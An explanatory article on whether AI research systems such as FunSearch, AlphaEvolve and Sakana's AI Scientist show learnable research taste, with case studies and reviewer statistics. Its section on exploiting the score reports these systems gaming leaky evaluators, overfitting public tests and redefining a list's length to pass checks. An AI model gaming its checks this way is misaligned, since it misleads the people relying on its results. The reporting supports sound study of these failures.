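# Whether AI scientist systems of 2023 to 2026 show learnable research taste

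## What research taste is and what would show that a machine had learned it

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. Scientists need it because they can think of far more projects than they have the time, money or equipment to carry out. They usually acquire it slowly, from supervisors and from projects that went wrong. Since about 2023, software that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and writes papers has raised the question of whether machines can have this ability too. Such software has produced some results that no person had found, but it is harder to establish whether it also judges what is worth doing or whether people still make that judgement.

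An AI scientist system is software built around a language model that carries out several steps of research, such as proposing an idea, testing it and writing it up. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Many AI scientist systems also include an evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions. If the task is to fit as many equal discs as possible into a box, the evaluator checks that no two discs overlap and counts them.

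Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model produces several answers to a task, each answer receives a reward, and training adjusts the weights so that answers like the better-rewarded ones become more likely. The reward may come from an evaluator, a person, or a second language model that rates the answers (an LLM judge). An outcome signal is any information a system receives about how an idea turned out, such as a test score, a laboratory result, a review or a citation count. The base model is the model before the training under study.

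### Three parts of taste

Suppose patients on a hospital ward keep falling at night. Problem selection is deciding that the falls deserve a study ahead of the ward's other problems. The staff then suggest that the cause is the new sleeping tablet, the dim corridor, or too few staff at night. Idea judgement is saying which explanation is most likely to be right, or would matter most if it were. Experimental taste is deciding how to test it. To test the tablet, the staff would first find out how much the number of falls varies from month to month, so that they don't mistake a chance drop for an effect. They would then change the tablet on one ward and keep it on another, without changing the lighting.

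People can easily have one of these abilities without the others. The nurse who saw that the falls mattered may wrongly blame the corridor. A doctor who correctly suspects the tablet may change both the tablet and the lighting in the same week, and then be unable to tell which change reduced the falls. The hospital's statistician could run a faultless trial of any question her colleagues give her, even if nobody needs the answer.

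There is some reason to expect a learner to acquire the parts of research taste at different speeds. An experiment often gives its result within hours or days, but it can take years to find out whether a problem was a good choice, so a career or a training run contains many more lessons in experimental taste than in problem selection. Idea judgement also involves two abilities, which the essay *You can't skip exploration* separates. One is coming up with promising proposals more often, and the other is telling better proposals from worse. A system might well produce a few excellent ideas among hundreds of poor ones but be unable to identify the excellent ones.

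### Competing definitions

Working researchers mostly use "taste" broadly, to cover every decision in a project where feedback is slow, the options are many and no procedure gives the right answer. These decisions include which problem to take on, which odd result to chase and when to drop a line of work. This definition is a poor basis for measurement because it doesn't specify when a judgement has proved right or wrong, so anyone who wants to measure taste has to decide whose verdict counts.

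For Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, the verdict is that of the research community. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact in citations. If $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations that paper $p$ receives in year $t$ after publication, the paper's potential impact is

$$I(p)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[c_t(p)],$$

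that is, its expected citations added up over all future years. (In practice a count over a limited period stands in for the endless sum.) A model's judgement is then the share of paper pairs, matched by field and date, in which it picks the paper with the larger $I$. Its ability to propose is the average $I$ of the follow-up ideas it writes when it starts from an existing paper. Tong and colleagues cite Hume in support, who thought that a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

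Citations do reflect such a verdict, but also fashion, the authors' fame and how easy the work is to build on. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher of science Khosrowi (2026) points out that the scientific literature contains only research that someone carried out and published, so systems trained on it can't learn from the ideas that researchers considered and dropped. He adds that the most useful recommendation may be a very promising project that scientists are unlikely to take up unprompted, and that a model that has learned what scientists tend to do next is poorly suited to recommending one.

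Other definitions rely on different judges. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, use journals' decisions to publish. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, use the judgements of experienced AI safety researchers who compared pairs of research proposals, so a model has taste to the extent that it agrees with those researchers. They estimate that human experts agree with this standard on only 77% of pairs, even after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and judgements made without strong confidence had been removed.

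Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measure taste by results rather than opinions. They define taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the outcomes, but they fix the problem in advance and measure only the experimental part. They divide the computing time a human expert needs to reach a given score by the time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 20 hours on a graphics processor and the model takes 10, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste by this measure. The best model scored 2.3, ahead of the experts. Baig and colleagues found that their best model reached 60% agreement, well short of the human figure. These findings are compatible because *TasteVal* tests experiments on a fixed problem, while Baig and colleagues tested judgments about which proposal deserves support.

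### Prediction, or optimisation inside a frame

On one view, taste is a kind of prediction and, like other kinds, improves with feedback. An experienced chemist has watched many projects succeed or fail and learned what a promising one looks like, mostly without being able to state the rule. A machine can process the records of far more projects than any chemist. Tong and colleagues conclude from citations that models can learn taste in this way, and Gong and colleagues conclude the same from publication decisions. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, reach a similar conclusion from the work records of AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by themselves. They trained a model on the reasoning of a second model that had been shown which decision turned out better, and the first model then made better decisions on unseen tasks. If this view is right, the main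 remaining obstacle is the supply of outcomes to learn from.

The rival view is that these systems optimise within a frame that people supply, which includes the question, the categories used to organise the data and the measure of success. *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an Asimov Press essay, argues that current AI predicts well inside existing frameworks, while the largest advances in science replace the framework. Its most telling example is the physician William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found that they clustered on low ground. Farr thought that noxious air collected there, but in fact the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. A model trained on his records could have predicted deaths better than he did and still have missed the cause, because he had organised the records around air. The essay also describes the Automated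 Mathematician, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s. It combined simple concepts, kept those that seemed interesting and reportedly rediscovered the prime numbers, but many of its discoveries were already implicit in the way its code represented mathematics.

Farr's case is mainly evidence against a model that learns from a fixed table. A system that can order new measurements is not confined to Farr's columns, although something still has to suggest that water is worth measuring. Replacing a framework is also a severe standard, since hardly any human scientist does it and nobody concludes that the rest have no taste. The essay's argument is stronger against learning from a community's verdict. After Michelson and Morley failed to detect the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, many physicists, including Michelson, continued to believe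 in it and looked for reasons why its effects stayed hidden. A model trained on the citations of those years would presumably have learned that the ether was a good subject to work on.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which also includes the ability to step outside the task and reconsider the goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem now is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Choosing research problems looks more like the general's work. However, Müller and Cannon use the distinction to criticise a standard argument that superintelligent AI would threaten human survival. That argument relies on the orthogonality thesis,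 that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which they find plausible only for instrumental intelligence. They make no claim about scientific discovery, so their paper is not evidence that discovery requires the ability to revise one's goals.

People argue about research taste partly because forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on it. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate its own development, software first takes over the coding, and the computing power available for experiments then becomes the bottleneck. From that point, taste multiplies the effect of computing power, since better-chosen experiments teach more per hour of machine time. If taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of AI capability arrives sooner than the last, even without extra hardware. When Jaffe and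 Sherburn put their own measurements into this model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, but they had to assume that problem selection improves as fast as the experimental taste they had measured. Some who work on the philosophy of science doubt that better optimisation would be enough. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, argue that an autonomous scientist needs some computable counterpart of curiosity, surprise and interest. They concede that they cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting, even with more than 4,000 machine-written ideas that senior scientists have rated. Khosrowi worries about whose standards of worth a system applies when it recommends a line of research, and whether those are the right ones.

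### Search and learned foresight

Many AI scientist systems work by search. A language model proposes a batch of candidates, an evaluator scores them, and the system feeds the best few back to the model as starting points for the next batch. This may go on for thousands of rounds and end in a result new to science. But the search can succeed without any part of the system predicting which candidate will score best. It also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model starts the next problem with no benefit from the last one.

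The final result cannot settle whether a system has taste. Suppose each proposal has one chance in 1,000 of beating the existing record. A system that tests 1,000 proposals then has about a 63% chance of at least one success. A second system that chooses well enough to give each proposal one chance in 50 reaches the same odds after about 50 tests. Both may produce the same discovery, and only the number of attempts shows that the second needed a twentieth of the work. The difference hardly matters when a test takes a second on a computer, but when it takes a month in a laboratory, the first system is useless because its 1,000 tests, run one at a time, would last more than 80 years.

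Learned foresight is the ability to choose a good research direction before testing it. Pan and colleagues formalize this using a project with history $h$, two possible next directions $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a measure $U$ of how the work ends. A model with taste picks the direction with the higher expected outcome, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, c_i]$, without seeing what happened later. When they gave such choices to 14 models, average accuracy was 62.3% where the history already contained a decisive fact, and 21.0% where only a further check or substantial later work could show which direction was better. Random guessing would score 25%, since a model had to answer correctly with the two options in both orders. The models were thus much better at using existing evidence than at predicting new evidence. Part of the gap may come from choices where nobody could have known the better direction in advance.

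In practice, search and foresight mix. A language model's proposals are far better than random ones from the start because its training text contains a great deal about what has worked before, and during a run it can also use earlier scores. *You can't skip exploration* argues that foresight doesn't make testing unnecessary, because even the best reasoner in the world would have to experiment to learn details that nobody yet knows. Developers can also train the model on a search's record of what worked and what failed. If the model then needs fewer attempts on new problems, some of what the search found by trial has become foresight.

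### What to ask of a study

People in this debate cite demonstrations, user reports and experiments as evidence of machine taste. How much each of these proves depends on the answers to four questions.

- Who chose the problem? If people did, the study cannot show problem selection, however impressive the result. Khosrowi draws the line between execution-level tasks, where people set the goal, and agenda-setting tasks, where the system helps to decide what is worth pursuing. Many systems that look open-ended still start from a field, a list of topics or a paper that someone gave them.

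- Who wrote the score? A score already contains a judgement of worth. Krenn and Champion describe Chef Watson, an IBM program of 2013 that invented recipes. It looked for dishes that were new, in the sense of departing from the general run of known recipes, and pleasant, as estimated from people's ratings of flavours. Chefs ranked many of the dishes as both. The program found them, but the IBM team had decided that surprise and pleasantness were what made a dish good.

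- Who picked the outputs that readers get to see? Krenn's group asked 110 research leaders to rate 4,400 machine-written ideas in a project called SciMuse. By Khosrowi's account, nearly a quarter of the ideas scored four or five out of five, and 394 received the top mark. An article that printed only those 394 would make the system look superb, and the taste on display would be that of the raters.

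- Did judgement improve over the base model after training on outcomes? A large model may judge well for many reasons, including that it has read about the very results it is supposed to predict. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore separate retrospective tests, which use finished work, from prospective ones, in which the model commits itself before the outcome exists. Comparison with the base model isolates what the training added. If the gain also holds for later years and for fields outside the training data, it is less likely to come from a surface cue such as a fashionable topic.

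## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search against a score that people write

FunSearch is the simplest well-known example of search with a language model. Google DeepMind built it to look for mathematical objects, and *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reported that it had found some larger than any known before. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, works the same way on a larger scale. Both need a problem for which a computer can score every attempt.

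### The loop

The user supplies an evaluator and an initial program, which can be trivial. It usually helps if the user also writes a skeleton, fixed code that surrounds the part FunSearch may change, because the model then works only on the difficult part. The system repeats the following steps:

1. It picks two earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt, the weaker one first, and adds the empty heading of a third version.
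3. The language model writes the third version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores the result. It discards programs that crash, take too long or produce something invalid.
5. The remaining programs go into the database.

The database consists of separate groups, called islands, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. Every four hours the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving one. Within an island it puts programs with identical results into clusters, and it picks cluster $i$ with probability

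$$P_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)},$$

where $s_i$ is the cluster's score and $T$ is a number called the temperature. At $T=1$, a cluster that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. As $T$ falls, the best cluster wins more and more often. Within a cluster, the system favours shorter programs.

The language model was Codey, an ordinary Google coding model, and its weights stayed fixed throughout, though some later systems also update the weights during the search. The formula, not the model, chose which programs to develop further, using the evaluator's scores. Because FunSearch tested every program, it didn't need the judgement about which ideas to pursue that a scientist needs when they can't test everything.

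### The cap set example

A cap set is a set of points on a grid with no three in a line. Each point is a list of $n$ coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic wraps around so that 3 counts as 0. Three different points are in a line if they add up to zero in every coordinate. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest cap sets have four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (2,2) would put three points in a line, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which wraps around to (0,0). Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, far too many to try every combination.

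Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote a program skeleton that builds a cap set one point at a time. It gives every point a priority and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that keeps the set valid. FunSearch changed only the function that computes the priorities, which at the start gave every point the same value. The best version it found produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, a new record.

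Only four of 140 runs reached 512, and the project used on the order of a million samples from the model. This looks like search with little foresight. Romera-Paredes and colleagues similarly thought the model used little of the problem's context, and they regarded it as a source of varied programs with an occasional interesting idea. Their results also depended little on which language model they used.

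People made one important judgement during the work, which was to pursue a symmetry they noticed in one of FunSearch's programs. FunSearch had first raised the best lower bound on a related quantity, the cap set capacity, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. This capacity describes how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added. The researchers read the winning program and saw that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three that looked interchangeable. They then restricted FunSearch to symmetric solutions, a much smaller space, and the bound rose to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total gain came after this step.

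FunSearch works best when the evaluator is fast and gives partial credit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded proof search because they saw no way to score a half-finished proof, although AI systems have since proved open conjectures by other methods.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems roughly as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
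|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One function, 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Also background, instructions and detailed feedback |
| Effect of stronger models | No benefit | Better results |

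AlphaEvolve can also start with tests that take little compute and run the more demanding ones only on candidates that pass. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method took 49 and had stood for 56 years. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google also uses a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

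In many of the mathematical runs, much of the trial and error has moved from the language model into the programs it writes, so the drop from millions of samples to thousands doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models have far better foresight. The evolved program in these runs is itself a search procedure. It gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and it may try millions of candidates in that time. Each of these trials takes far less compute than a sample from the language model.

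Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed, and found that the quality of the proposals and the selection among them both mattered on the matrix problem. Results got worse when the system used only a small language model, and when it kept showing the model the initial program instead of the best earlier attempts.

### Sixty-seven problems

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the Fields medallist Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They took solved and unsolved problems from the literature and could restate most of them as a search for an object with the best possible score. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several.

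The researchers ran AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, the evolved program looks for one good object of a fixed size. In generalizer mode, it must construct a good object for any size, and its score is an average over many sizes. Generalizer mode is harder but more useful to mathematicians, who can study the construction and try to prove that it always works. In one case, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated to analyse easily. The researchers simplified it by hand and found a better one, which became the subject of a separate paper by Tao.

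#### Cheap and expensive models

On one test problem from analysis, Georgiev and colleagues compared 50 runs that used a cheap language model with 20 that used an expensive one, which cost about 15 times as much per unit of text it read and 30 times as much per unit it wrote. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but running it many times was still the least expensive way to beat the published record, costing a few dollars in total. The gap in calls tended to be larger on harder problems, and on one of these the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, perhaps because its weaker ideas added variety.

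#### Expert advice

AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one test, the researchers asked for small Nikodym sets in a plane with $q^2$ points. In a Nikodym set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about $q\log q$ of the $q^2$ points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, without saying how, and it eventually found several constructions that did. For $q$ near 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means leaving out a million points instead of about 92,000. The model evidently could write the better programs, but its search had not moved towards them until the researchers said that a smaller set was possible.

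AlphaEvolve needed more help with another problem, which concerns difference bases. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to $n$. For example, the differences in {0, 1, 4, 6} include every number from 1 to 6. The aim is to minimize the square of the set's size divided by $n$. In this example, that is 16/6, or about 2.667. The record was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat it alone, but reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, the Singer difference sets. The researchers say AlphaEvolve gets as much as it can out of a piece of advice while keeping to the advice's main idea.

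#### Failures

The exact constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve's search mode reached 1.5080. Its generalizer mode stopped at 1.5, and hints from earlier research raised that only to about 1.533. In a problem about closed curves, AlphaEvolve found the circle but missed a known family of ovals that do equally well. Sometimes it found the answer almost at once, as with the bell-shaped curve for the Hausdorff–Young inequality. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to recall, since the answer is well known. In the Hardy–Littlewood case, the models seemed not to match the score to the published result. At least some of what looks like good judgement in these systems is therefore memory.

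Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to assemble. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Exploiting the score

A search optimizes whatever its evaluator rewards, even when the evaluator is wrong. On the first problem they tried, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any mathematical function and estimated areas under its curve numerically. They measured the curve's height at a limited number of points, so a jagged enough function could make the estimate wrong. AlphaEvolve always ended up with such functions, which received impossibly high scores. The researchers call an evaluator with this kind of flaw leaky. They later had more success on similar problems when they allowed only functions made of flat steps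 of fixed width. On another problem, they compared a fast but leaky evaluator with a slower one that used exact fractions.

Overfitting is a less obvious form of the same problem. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four openly available systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Some tasks came from programming contests, which have public tests and hidden tests that decide the final result. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the contest problems they were scored on. On one problem, a system's score on the public tests improved while its contest rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

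Exploits like these show that someone outside the loop has to judge whether a high score is worth having. They don't show that the model has bad taste, because the loop doesn't require the model to make that judgment.

### How mathematicians arrived at their objectives

For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 11 academic mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, interviewed them, and analysed their messages and the records of more than 2,300 experiments. The participants chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and the work led to several papers.

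Few participants began with a complete objective. Most typed a short description, and a language-model assistant used it to draft the problem statement, the initial program and the evaluator. The participants then ran quick tests, looked at pictures of the results and corrected the draft. One participant deliberately spent little time on the description because correcting the assistant's guess was easier. A typical series of experiments began with short runs that the user stopped and changed, and ended with runs of several days. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process intentmaking, in which people find out what they want to ask by seeing what the system does with their earlier attempts.

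One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. The score only counted hyperplanes, so it didn't show whether a solution with six was close to working with five. The participant considered giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a heavy penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions and still prefer complete ones. The participant's warning relied on knowing which near misses are useful in this problem, information that the original score lacked.

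Participants also spent much effort closing loopholes. One reported that a program had defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. A second assistant checked each new evaluator for known weaknesses before a run and caught many, but others appeared only during the search. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluator during a run, so the users had to stop the run, repair the evaluator and start again.

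The system wrote and tested the programs, often for days at a time. The participants decided whether a rising score meant real progress, whether a good result was luck or a new strategy, and which ideas deserved a new experiment. The study doesn't show that people are needed to make these decisions, because it had no comparison group in which a model revised the objectives. The participants also had help from the developers and no strict limit on computing, so other users may work differently. But people no longer drafted the score entirely by themselves, though they still decided when the draft was right.

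### Whether better proposals show idea judgement

A model that reaches the same result in half as many calls must be making better proposals before it sees their scores. This is a form of foresight, and the comparison of cheap and expensive models is good evidence for it because the loop stayed the same. But this foresight is limited to the next change to a program whose purpose is already fixed. It also shows only one of the two abilities that make up idea judgement, coming up with promising proposals. The other is telling which of two untested proposals is better. The loop never requires this, so a model that couldn't do it might perform just as well.

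The runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed suggest that even this local judgement has clear limits. They used a language model to classify every change to a program and checked a sample against human labels. The most common change was tuning a number, such as a step size. Changes to a program's structure were much rarer, but their odds of improving the score were about 1.5 times higher. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, and this share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. In a researcher, returning to discarded ideas this way would suggest poor judgement, but the models may not have seen what earlier steps had removed.

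Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned the numbers in them with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose the next setting to try. With only 24 evaluations per program, the tuned program matched or beat the best score of the whole run in 13 of 15 comparisons. On these problems, a method that uses no mathematical knowledge could therefore have replaced most of the language model's later work. This doesn't apply to the structural changes made earlier, and the runs lasted only 100 rounds, far fewer than a large AlphaEvolve experiment.

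Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much the selection contributes. They compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open system like AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. The first method asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. The first did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so small differences mean little, but the model's unselected proposals were clearly good enough for many of these problems.

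The two simple methods were not good enough for every problem. One problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so this result doesn't show how much of its lead came from selection.

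### What the formulation contributed

If simple and elaborate searches often reach the same score, something else must limit them. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on an uncertainty inequality, a problem in Fourier analysis in which lower numbers are better. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods had all improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions and be easier to optimise. ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods all reached 0.3482 on the new version, on the same $20 budget. Georgiev and colleagues used another formulation from the literature and reached 0.3216 with AlphaEvolve, though mathematicians had already announced 0.3102. On this problem, the formulation, which people chose, mattered far more than the search method.

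Hints in the prompt can have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for a circle-packing problem contains expert suggestions, such as placing larger circles near the centre. Gideoni and colleagues found that it reached the best bound in all three runs with these suggestions and in one of three without them. The starting program also matters, and a better one doesn't always help. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a scheduling task in which a search that started from a simple rule ended with a better result than one that started from a stronger rule, because the stronger rule had narrowed the exploration.

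People also chose nearly all the problems. Novikov and colleagues say that Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems behind their new mathematical results and advised on how to formulate them. A literature-search tool built on Google's Gemini 2.5 model suggested one exception, the difference bases problem. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product, and users still supply the starting code and the measures of success, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. Because these systems are designed to leave such choices to people, they offer almost no evidence about whether a model could choose problems well.

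## The AI Scientist and other pipelines that generate and filter their own ideas

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need a person to turn a problem into a score before they start. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers, starts from a research area, though its first version also needed some code and sample ideas. Language models propose the questions, run the experiments, write the paper and review it. The system works on machine learning because experiments in that field can run entirely on a computer, whereas systems for laboratory biology mostly rank hypotheses for people to test. Sakana released the first version in 2024 and the second in 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes both.

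### Where the system makes judgements

The system first judges ideas, which it keeps in a growing list called an archive. In version 1, the user supplies a template, which is working code for a simple experiment, and one or two seed ideas. The prompt casts the model as an ambitious PhD student, includes the code and all earlier ideas, and requests the next impactful and creative idea. The model must explain its motivation, outline an experiment, and rate the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. For example, it gave 9, 8 and 8 to a proposal for an image-generation technique that handles overall structure and fine detail separately. Version 2 needs no template. It starts with a broad topic and drafts something like a paper's abstract before any code exists.

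In version 1, these ratings seem to have had no effect, although they look like judgements of the ideas. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested that version independently. They found that the system did not use the ratings in any later step, so ideas went forward regardless of how interesting the model had rated them.

The next step is a literature filter. The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for up to ten rounds and reads the abstracts of the top ten results each time. It is prompted to be a harsh critic and to reject any idea that overlaps significantly with published work. This checks whether an idea is new but not whether it is worth pursuing, so a pointless idea can pass because nobody thought it worth publishing.

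Version 1 then ran up to five experiments, each building on the one before. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) found that this often led to short-sighted experimentation, so version 2 explores a tree of experiments instead. It works in four stages, in which it gets a simple prototype to run, tunes the prototype's settings, carries out the main experiments, and removes components one at a time to see what each contributes. At every step, the system either repairs an experiment that failed or develops one that worked. A language model chooses which working experiment to develop, based on the experiment's scores, how training went and the quality of the plots. After each stage, a model also picks the best experiment as the starting point for the next stage.

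A language model chooses the measures of success right after the idea is generated, whereas in AlphaEvolve a person writes the score. This part of the pipeline therefore calls for some experimental taste. Deciding which branch to develop also takes some prediction of where more work will help, but the model has already seen the branch's first results, which makes this easier than judging an untested idea.

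### The workshop test

In the best-known test of the system, Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, a workshop that welcomed negative results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two fell below it. The researchers had agreed in advance to withdraw all three, so the organisers never made a final decision, but said they would in all likelihood have accepted the highest-scoring paper.

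The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two of three typical submissions would be accepted, but only one of the system's three was. This could easily be bad luck, since three typical submissions would get one acceptance or none about a fifth of the time. The researchers also reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

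People set the theme and filtered the output at each stage. According to the supplement to Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a longer edition of the *Nature* paper, the three papers came from 161 ideas, 30 attempts at experiments and 37 write-ups. Two of them came from a shared pool of 25 ideas. The third, on detecting crop pests, came from a pool of 136. For that paper, the researchers rewrote the prompt to favour practical fields such as agriculture and public health, picked several real-world datasets, and then chose the one idea that suited the pest data.

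Their stated criteria were mostly about fit and correctness:

- The idea had to match the workshop's topic and be something that current models could carry out.
- The code had to run without errors, and the experiment had to test the stated hypothesis.
- The paper had to have working citations, no missing or duplicated figures, and the right length.

Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), describes the last choice more loosely, as submitting the three papers the team thought were best, taking quality and diversity into account.

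Lu and colleagues point out that without the filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with many others and at a higher cost. This is a good answer to the suspicion that people improved the papers. It doesn't support the case for machine taste, because people picked one idea out of 136, and that task requires judging ideas. They may have needed little taste to apply such criteria, but the test did not show whether the system could have made the choice itself.

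The good reviews also don't show that the system had picked a promising idea. The successful paper proposed a penalty that keeps a network's representations of successive symbols close together. The system's hypothesis was that this would help the network combine familiar parts in new ways, but the penalty didn't significantly improve results and sometimes made them worse. The workshop sought negative results, so its reviewers could reward a clear report of this failure. Yamada and colleagues criticised the paper for not explaining why the penalty should have worked. They also found that about 57% of the test examples had appeared in the training data, a flaw visible only in the code.

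### The Automated Reviewer as a judge

At the end of the pipeline, an LLM judge called the Automated Reviewer evaluates the finished paper. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference, and combine them into a decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's actual decisions on submitted papers. For a human comparison, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. They treated one committee's decisions as correct and scored the other's against them.

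| Judge | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the judge would accept, and the false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it would reject. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers, so guessing scores 0.5. The papers from 2025 appeared after the model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised the decisions on them. Balanced accuracy dropped only slightly on these papers, from 0.69 to 0.66, which suggests that memorisation contributed little, if anything, to the earlier score.

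The Automated Reviewer matches the human committee in balanced accuracy, but it rejects few good papers and lets through about half of the bad ones. The human committee, by contrast, rejected about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted and let through few that the other had rejected.

This is a serious weakness in a system that selects its own work, because most of what such a system produces is weak. Suppose that 10 out of 100 generated papers deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 8 of the 10 good papers and about 47 of the 90 others, so only 15% of its choices would be good. A judge with the human error rates would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones, so 24% would be good. In general, a judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is good by

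$$\frac{1-\text{false negative rate}}{\text{false positive rate}},$$

which is about 1.6 for the Automated Reviewer and 2.8 for the human committee.

The problem depends partly on the prompt. When Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject a paper if uncertain, the false positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.18 and the false negative rate rose from 0.15 to 0.41, which would raise the multiplier from about 1.9 to 3.3. When they told it to accept if uncertain, it accepted 88% of the rejected papers. They kept the neutral prompt because neither instruction meaningfully improved the overall results. The strict instruction looks like the better choice for a system that filters its own papers, although the margins of error were wide.

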